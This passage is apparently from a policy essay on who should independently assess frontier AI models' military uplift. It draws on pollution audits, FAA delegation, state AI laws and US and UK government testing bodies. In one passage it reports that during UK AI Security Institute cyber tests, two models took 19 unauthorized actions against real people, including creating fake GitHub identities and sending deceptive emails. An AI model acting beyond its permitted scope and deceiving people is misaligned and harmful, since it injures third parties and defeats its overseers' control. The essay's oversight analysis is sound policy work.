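The court that created the system had added safeguards much like those now proposed for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. These rules did not prevent false reporting. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile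 plant cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- Selection: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Payment: a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
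- Rechecks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were also just below the limit.

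| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the rechecks found.

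In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the plant was not their customer. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The evidence for this result is weaker than the evidence on false reports. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also raised that group's average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the difference to 0.11, although the researchers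 had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Honest reports reduced pollution mostly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them. When an inspection found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 50% above the limit.

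### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them at once. The sample was too small to test the changes separately.

Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor who earned a good fee from the pool. Rechecks alone would be a weak deterrent if auditors still won more business by being known as lenient. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

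There are two clues about the effects of individual parts of the reform, but neither comes from random variation. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after their work for another client was rechecked, apparently because they realized it could happen again. The Gujarat results would not be evidence for an AI reform that changed only who pays the evaluator, without adding rechecks or stopping developers from choosing their evaluators.

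### Who pays the factory inspector?

A study of factory labor audits gives a better idea of the effect of payment alone, which is modest. Global brands use auditing firms to check their suppliers' factories for child labor, unpaid wages and unsafe conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large firm between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others.

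Comparing audits of the same factory, Short and colleagues found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so the difference linked to who paid was about as large as the difference linked to four courses. Unannounced visits made no clear difference.

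These audits were not part of an experiment, though interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence who paid. No second team rechecked the factories, so the study shows that reports differed but not which were right. Factories had less power than the plants in Gujarat. The brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. If that explains the small effect, preventing developers from choosing their evaluators may matter more than preventing them from paying.

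The amount of business at stake may matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's planes

By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify that a new airliner's design meets US safety rules, lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the work on its behalf. The practice is older than the FAA. In 2005 the agency created its current program, Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs a unit of such employees. Boeing pays the people in its unit, but they are supposed to be independent of the company when they act for the FAA. The agency can reverse their decisions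 or withdraw their authority.

The FAA delegates because it has few staff and wants them to concentrate on new technology and the most safety-critical questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), the office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees. Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

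Investigators examined this arrangement after two 737 MAX crashes in which flight-control software relying on a single sensor had pushed the plane's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell it important information, according to AirInsight, an aviation trade site. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors, along with the pressure to compete with a new Airbus model.

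The FAA also investigated whether managers had put undue pressure on these employees, and sent Boeing two formal letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). A later Senate Commerce Committee document described the pressure as a continuing problem that the FAA was still investigating, and reported that Boeing had not listened to engineers with relevant expertise while certifying the plane.

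In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act bans interference with company employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, such as putting undue pressure on them or giving them unrelated work. It also covers how companies select these employees, gives them FAA safety advisers, and protects whistleblowers. The act repealed two parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as it could. But Congress did not end delegation, so Boeing still pays the people who certify its planes.

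The Boeing case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. It has no comparison group, the crashes had several causes, and nobody can know whether government engineers would have caught the flaw. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. An AI developer's position is worse in one respect, because the staff who assess a frontier model for a US developer work only for the developer, while Boeing's certifiers had a legal duty to an outside agency that could overrule them.

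### A pooled fund for AI evaluations

For AI, the Gujarat design would mean a fund that every frontier developer pays into and none controls. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) makes the general case for having a regulator choose AI auditors or pay them from a central fund. It also suggests an oversight board that could rotate auditors, discipline them, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

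Brundage and colleagues list similar options, including industry levies, pools run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or by business customers in high-stakes fields. They don't recommend any yet because there is little evidence about how well these options work. Insurers usually have good reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but probably not of military uplift, since victims of an army's attack would rarely have a claim on the developer's policy.

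A small levy on developers could pay for a lot of testing. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $33 million. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest bodies that test frontier models, has an annual budget of £66 million, according to Brundage and colleagues. The levy would have to be compulsory and independent of the results, or a developer could withhold payment in response to an unwelcome finding. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem because the researchers raised the money themselves.

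The fund would keep a list of qualified evaluators, pick one at random for each major model, and pay a fixed fee covering the full cost of the work. Evaluators on the list could not do other paid work for a developer, because consulting fees would bring the conflict back. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns of this problem with auditors appointed by a public body. The same rule could cover work for the developer's military customers.

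For a random fifth of evaluations, the fund would send a second team to repeat some of the tests on the same model version. The first team would not know in advance which of its results the second team would check. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the rechecks were not allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they were not competing with the auditors for work. For the same reason, the second team should come from outside the list, perhaps from a university or a government institute.

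Paying AI assessors for accuracy would need a different formula from the one in Gujarat, where auditors lost money if their readings were far from the rechecks in either direction. A test can show only that a model is at least as capable as the result, so two teams that both made a half-hearted effort would agree closely and both miss the danger. The second team should therefore get more time than the first and a bonus for finding abilities that the first team missed.

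### The canceled trial

Choosing an evaluator by lot would not, by itself, restore the trial of military uplift that the bidding developer canceled. Gujarat's auditors had to measure a fixed list of pollutants, so no plant could drop sulfur dioxide from its audit. If the developer could still write its own list of domains, it could leave out military planning, and even an honest evaluator would learn nothing about it. The fund would have to write the list and require a trial of military uplift from any developer that sells to armed forces or is bidding to do so.

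Suppose the fund pays a team $2 million to run the trial. Army officers and college students plan an attack, half of them with the model's help, and outside judges score the plans without knowing who had help. The team reports that the model raised scores by 10%. A second team spends longer drawing out the model's abilities and finds a 30% increase. The developer could not dismiss either team or cut its fee, whichever figure it preferred, and the fund could publish both results.

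### What pollution has and military uplift lacks

The gap between 10% and 30% would be much harder to interpret than a gap between two pollution readings. Auditors and recheckers in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large and consistent difference pointed to false reporting. AI evaluators have no common method. Brundage and colleagues note that small differences in setup, model version or even query timing can substantially change a result. So the fund could not assume that the first team had been lazy or dishonest, and a formula that cut the team's pay might punish it for using a different but reasonable method.

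Pollution also has a legal limit, which for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic meter of air, so the researchers could see auditors bunching their readings just below it. Nobody has set a limit for military uplift, and with only a few major models a year, a suspicious pattern would take a long time to appear. Without a limit, there is also no penalty for exceeding one. The dirtiest plants cleaned up when honest reports put them at risk of closure, but a developer could release a model despite an honest report of high military uplift.

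The shortage of evaluators would weaken the lottery. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organizations that test frontier AI had only a few hundred specialist staff in total. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Many evaluators also specialize in one kind of risk. If only two teams were qualified to test military planning, the developer would know both before the draw. The fund could instead draw individual experts from several organizations, but they would need time to learn to work together. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* points out that appointment by a public body can also add delays.

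Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors could keep an assignment for more than a year where this learning takes a long time. An AI evaluator might stay with a developer for two years before the next draw. Longer assignments may have a drawback, though, since returning auditors in the labor audits reported slightly fewer violations.

In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report, although audits were a legal duty and the penalty could be closure and the loss of water and electricity. Some were exempt or had shut down, but others risked the penalty, and the researchers suspected that the plants that did not file included especially dirty ones. A voluntary fund for AI would have the same weakness, because the developer with the most to hide could decline to join. Illinois's SB 315 will avoid that weakness,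 but it lets developers hire their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

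## Can a government assess military uplift when it is also the buyer?

A government could require every developer to undergo testing and could do the testing itself, so that no developer could choose its assessor. It also has expertise that most private evaluators lack. Its weapons designers and military planners know what an attack requires, its staff can read classified contracts, and its laboratories can run secret tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give federal testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

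But the US government also buys these models. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to give their staff wide access to the most capable models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April, Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. A buyer can therefore ask a developer to weaken the safeguards that an assessor is supposed to check.

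A government that buys a model has a different bias from the company that sells it. The Pentagon has good reason to measure military uplift accurately, because soldiers may die if they rely on a model that plans badly. It has much less reason to treat the uplift as a danger, accept a safeguard that reduces it, or tell the public how large it is. Its view of the uplift also depends on who has the model, since it would welcome help with planning an attack for the US Army but see the same help for a rival as a threat. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish between measuring a risk and accepting it. Armed forces are well placed to measure military uplift but badly placed to decide how much of it society should accept.

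Procurement law treats a contractor with a stake in what it assesses as having impaired objectivity, but those rules don't restrict the agencies that hire contractors. The government also has the power to punish the developers it would assess, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### What the state laws leave out

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk". The law uses this term for a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

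- give "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes any risk from "Lawful activity of the federal government", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois use virtually identical definitions with the same exclusion, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Applying the wording to hypothetical attacks that each kill 60 people shows how much it omits.

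| Attack | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists make nerve gas with expert-level help from the model | Yes | Chemical weapon |
| Terrorists plan a truck bombing with the model's help | No | Conventional weapon, and people direct the attack |
| US Army officers plan a lawful missile strike with the model's help | No | Same reason, and also lawful federal activity |
| A US drone run by the model kills without supervision in a lawful operation | No | Lawful federal activity |
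| A foreign army's drone does the same | Unclear | The exclusion covers only the US government, but killing in a lawful war may not count as murder |

Most military uplift would fall outside the definition without the exclusion for federal activity, because armies mainly use conventional weapons and people usually direct them. Even a terrorist's use of the model to plan a bombing falls outside the definition.

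An auditor under Illinois's SB 315 could therefore check the biological and cyber tests that the bidding developer promised, but would have no reason to ask about the canceled trial of attack planning. Even if the company voluntarily added military planning to its framework, the auditor might leave it out of the audit, because Illinois's law closely follows California's, which defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

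California's ban on misleading statements has the same limit, because it covers only false claims about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A developer could tell the Pentagon that its model greatly improves attack planning, then tell the public that the improvement is small, without clearly breaking the ban. Developers may also redact published documents to protect national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

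Legislators probably excluded federal activity because states have little constitutional power over the armed forces. But a state could require a company to measure what its product adds to attack planning without regulating how soldiers use it. The federal government might object that even such a requirement interferes with defense procurement, and no court has settled the question.

### What the EU's military exclusion leaves in force

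The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act covers only systems that serve exclusively military purposes. According to the Act's introductory text, the law still applies to a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes.

The exclusion also refers to AI systems, which are finished products, but the duty to test for systemic risk applies to the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army must still evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. However, if the developer retrains a copy and supplies it only to the army, it could argue that the copy falls outside the law.

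The remaining duties could in principle cover military uplift. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public safety and security, and the Code of Practice calls for companies to look for risks beyond the four it names. A developer could count help with conventional weapons among them. But the developer makes that judgment first, and the European Commission does not appear to have told any company to include it. EU countries also remain responsible for their own national security, so the Commission would have little authority over how a European army uses a model.

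### Federal testing in the United States

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

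CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and CAISI can't order a developer to fix a problem or delay a release. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Developers and participating agencies can learn the results, but the public depends on what CAISI or the developer chooses to publish.

CAISI's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but its remit may be wider. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who take part in evaluations and give feedback. When the Commerce Department announced the taskforce in November 2024, it listed conventional military capabilities among the subjects for testing. The founding members included the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which later signed the July 2025 agreements with four developers. CAISI does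 not appear to have published any test of attack planning or conventional weapons design. If the taskforce has run one in secret, this office, a buyer itself, may well have taken part.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department. Officials must create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

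Offensive hacking is a form of military uplift, so the NSA's process covers part of the subject. But the NSA's director has traditionally also led US Cyber Command, which attacks enemy networks. An official with both jobs would judge how dangerous a capability is while having a use for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another objection, that the director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors.

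The White House finished the accompanying framework for developers in August but still had not published it by October 13, when Conner examined it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Outsiders can't tell whether help with conventional warfare counts as a national security risk. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review.

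Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge of frontier AI oversight, argued that this oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A civilian agency would be further removed from the military customer, although it would still answer to the same president and need help from the armed forces to test military planning.

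### Has the government blocked a model?

The executive order does not give the government power to stop a release, but the government has other powers. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

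The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes a 2018 export-control law as the most likely source of authority. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but the company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models.

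The restrictions ended after several weeks. Newsday (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 went only to US organizations that the government had approved. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme had become voluntary in name only. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement confirms that the government asked for the limited launch.

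A government can therefore bind a developer even without a dedicated AI licensing law. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the Commerce Department was reacting to test results, reports of weak safeguards or the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The directive, as Anthropic described it, also covered only foreigners' access. This is how one would expect a government to treat military uplift if it wanted to deny a capability to rivals and keep it for itself.

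### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department, not the Ministry of Defence. Like CAISI, it tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to stop a release. Its work covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the strength of safeguards. It works with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, which gives it access to weapons experts. However, it does not appear to have published a trial of conventional military planning.

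The institute has disclosed at least one serious failure of its own. During its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards to see their full abilities. A government team testing attack planning with an unrestricted model would need stronger containment than this.

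Britain's civilian tester, the AI Security Institute, has some connection to the government's interest in using AI. In July 2025 its parent department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both cooperation on security research and wider use of AI in government. But the institute doesn't buy weapons, so it is further removed from military customers than the NSA is.

| Government body | Who learns the results | Power over a release | Military uplift |
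|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Developers and agencies; the public sometimes | None | Cyber, biological and chemical; no published trial of conventional warfare |
| NSA under Executive Order 14409 | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None under the order | Cyber only, under the order |
| Commerce Department's export controls | The company concerned | Can restrict access, especially by foreigners | No published standard |
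| UK AI Security Institute | Developers and officials; the public sometimes | None | Cyber, biological and chemical; no published trial of conventional warfare |

### The office that tests the Pentagon's weapons

Congress faced a similar conflict in the early 1980s, when the armed services were both developing weapons and judging whether they worked. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The Senate approved the idea 91 to 5.

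The president nominates the director of operational testing and the Senate confirms the choice, as MeriTalk notes. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the officials who run weapons programs. Operational tests examine whether a weapon is useful in realistic combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. In 1986, after a dispute over unrealistic tests of the Bradley armored vehicle, Congress strengthened the law to include live-fire testing.

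For a major program, the director must approve the test plan before operational testing starts. The manufacturer's employees generally can't help conduct the tests. The director then reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Full production can't begin until Congress has received the report. But the director can't forbid production, and the secretary may go ahead with it after an unfavorable report.

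The office had a clear success early on. In 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York gun, on which the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion, after new tests showed that it did little to protect troops. However, a program can grow while testing continues. The Pentagon did not approve full production of the F-35 fighter until March 2024, after the office had completed its assessment. By then, the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 jets under what the rules call low-rate production.

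Cases like these show that independent testers can give political leaders a reason to cancel an expensive program. They can't establish how many bad weapons the office has prevented, because no comparable set of programs went without it. AI models would be harder to control in this way, since a developer can give a new model to thousands of users on the day it signs a contract. The closest equivalent to low-rate production would be a pilot with one command, followed by a test before wider use.

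The 2025 AI agreements may not have qualified for the office's full scrutiny. At the time, a program usually counted as major if officials expected it to cost more than roughly $500 million to develop or $3 billion to buy. Each agreement was capped at $200 million. The director or the secretary could designate a smaller program as major, but nothing public shows that either did so.

The office also has a different purpose from a safety evaluator. It would approve of a model that greatly helped soldiers plan attacks, because the customer wants that help. Its methods would still be useful for measuring military uplift, and another body could decide whether the result was dangerous.

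### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, seven weeks before the Pentagon announced its four AI agreements, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery (Military Times, 2025).

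In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf connected the cuts to the AI agreements. She argued that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the awards' timetable allowed. She saw the smaller office as a sign that the Pentagon wanted faster adoption without the checks it had used since the 1980s.

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Remaining staff took on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. They told GAO that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The loss of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

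An August 2026 letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO's findings that authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 and programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173. The drop in authorized positions was larger than the drop in actual staff that Defense One reported. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted only programs under operational testing and found that they fell from 251 to 152. POGO's *Fact Sheet* notes that one of the programs dropped was the Army's Next Generation Squad Weapon, which includes the first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family.

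Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. The armed services still run their own tests, and GAO identified no weapon that had failed in combat because of the reorganization. However, the office now depends more on the services, which Congress created it to check.

Officials interviewed by GAO also worried that the services could avoid some operational and live-fire testing by using a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. The AI developers' prototype agreements use a different legal form, but they pose the same difficulty for an assessor whose strongest powers apply to large, conventional programs.

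Congress tried to protect the office in the 2026 defense act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for its duties. According to the August letter, the Pentagon was not complying, and the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. An AI assessor's legal independence would be similarly fragile if its staff, data and publications depended on the department it assesses.

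### Inspectors general and Congress

The Defense Department's inspector general could investigate whether officials pressed a developer to weaken a safeguard or ignored an unfavorable test. The office can subpoena documents from contractors, so it could ask for the disputed drafts of OpenAI's Pentagon contract and any related messages to the company's safety staff. It reports to Congress but can only recommend changes, and the defense secretary may stop an investigation involving sensitive operations or intelligence if he informs Congress. In January 2025 Trump fired the department's inspector general along with more than a dozen others, which suggests that the position is less independent of the buyer than its legal status implies.

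Congressional committees have stronger tools. They can subpoena both sides, hold closed hearings and refuse to fund a program. They don't buy the models, although members may want defense jobs in their districts or fear appearing weak on national security. They mainly lack information. The August letter asked the Pentagon 26 sets of questions about the test office, including a request for the analysis behind the cuts. Tech Policy Press argues that a member of Congress should at least be able to find out what makes an AI model subject to the new federal framework.

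GAO could supply some of the missing expertise. It works for Congress, has staff with security clearances and already reviews weapons programs. It could compare what a developer told the Pentagon about a model's military abilities with what the company published in its system card. GAO doesn't test frontier models before release, so Congress would have to give it more specialists and a right to see developers' unpublished evaluations.

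### Cleared independent panels

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers to check the NSA's standards for covered models. These centers, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

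This removes the seller's conflict of interest but not the buyer's. The Federation of American Scientists itself notes that the centers work under Defense Department contracts. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the test office's data until the 2025 reorganization ended that work. A center reporting an inconvenient level of military uplift would know that the Pentagon can end such arrangements.

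Congress could instead pay a panel directly and appoint members for fixed terms. In 1988 it created a partial model, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's experts have security clearances and examine nuclear weapons sites, but they don't work for the Energy Department, which runs the sites. The board can't close a site, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. A similar panel for AI could publish a conclusion such as "the model substantially improves attack planning" while keeping the scenarios secret. Its experts would mostly come from the armed forces and weapons laboratories, so it would need rules about their recent and future jobs.

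Critics will say that industry could capture such a body or a president could politicize it. An essay in War on the Rocks replies that the existing system already lets unverified corporate claims influence public decisions. On this view, the new body only has to be better insulated than the current system. That standard is reasonable, but the treatment of the weapons testing office suggests that insulation must include a separate budget and control over publication, as well as a Senate-confirmed director.

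In the bidding developer's case, the panel could require the canceled trial before the Pentagon deployed the model. It could also insist on testing the version the Pentagon would receive, which had fewer safeguards. The panel would send the full results to Congress and publish a short conclusion. The Pentagon could help write realistic scenarios, but it would not score the plans or decide what the public learned.

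### OpenAI's offer to help the overseers

Most of these bodies lack the AI expertise that developers have. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI promised government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. The company will also help them try out tools for examining the inputs, outputs and other records behind officials' AI-assisted decisions. Oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible".

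The program is about how governments use AI, not whether OpenAI assessed its models honestly. OpenAI's separate principles for national security work make the same distinction. OpenAI says it is the wrong institution to oversee government use of AI but offers to help regulators, auditors, courts and lawmakers understand it. Without that help, an inspector general might spend months learning what records an AI agent keeps and which could reveal a mistake.

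Relying on expertise supplied by the company can still reintroduce the conflict of interest. Trainers who work for OpenAI would influence which failures inspectors learn to look for, and credits encourage inspectors to rely on OpenAI's models. An auditor might then use one OpenAI model to investigate a decision that another had influenced. METR faced a similar problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's promise to leave findings with the institutions protects the findings from editing, but they could still omit problems that the training or tools miss.

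Oversight bodies could reduce this problem by getting training from several developers and independent evaluators, buying their own computing time, and repeating important analyses with a rival's model. They would also need to ask about topics outside OpenAI's program, including which tests of military uplift the company had considered and dropped. Five million dollars is only 2.5% of the ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement, so Congress could easily afford the same training.
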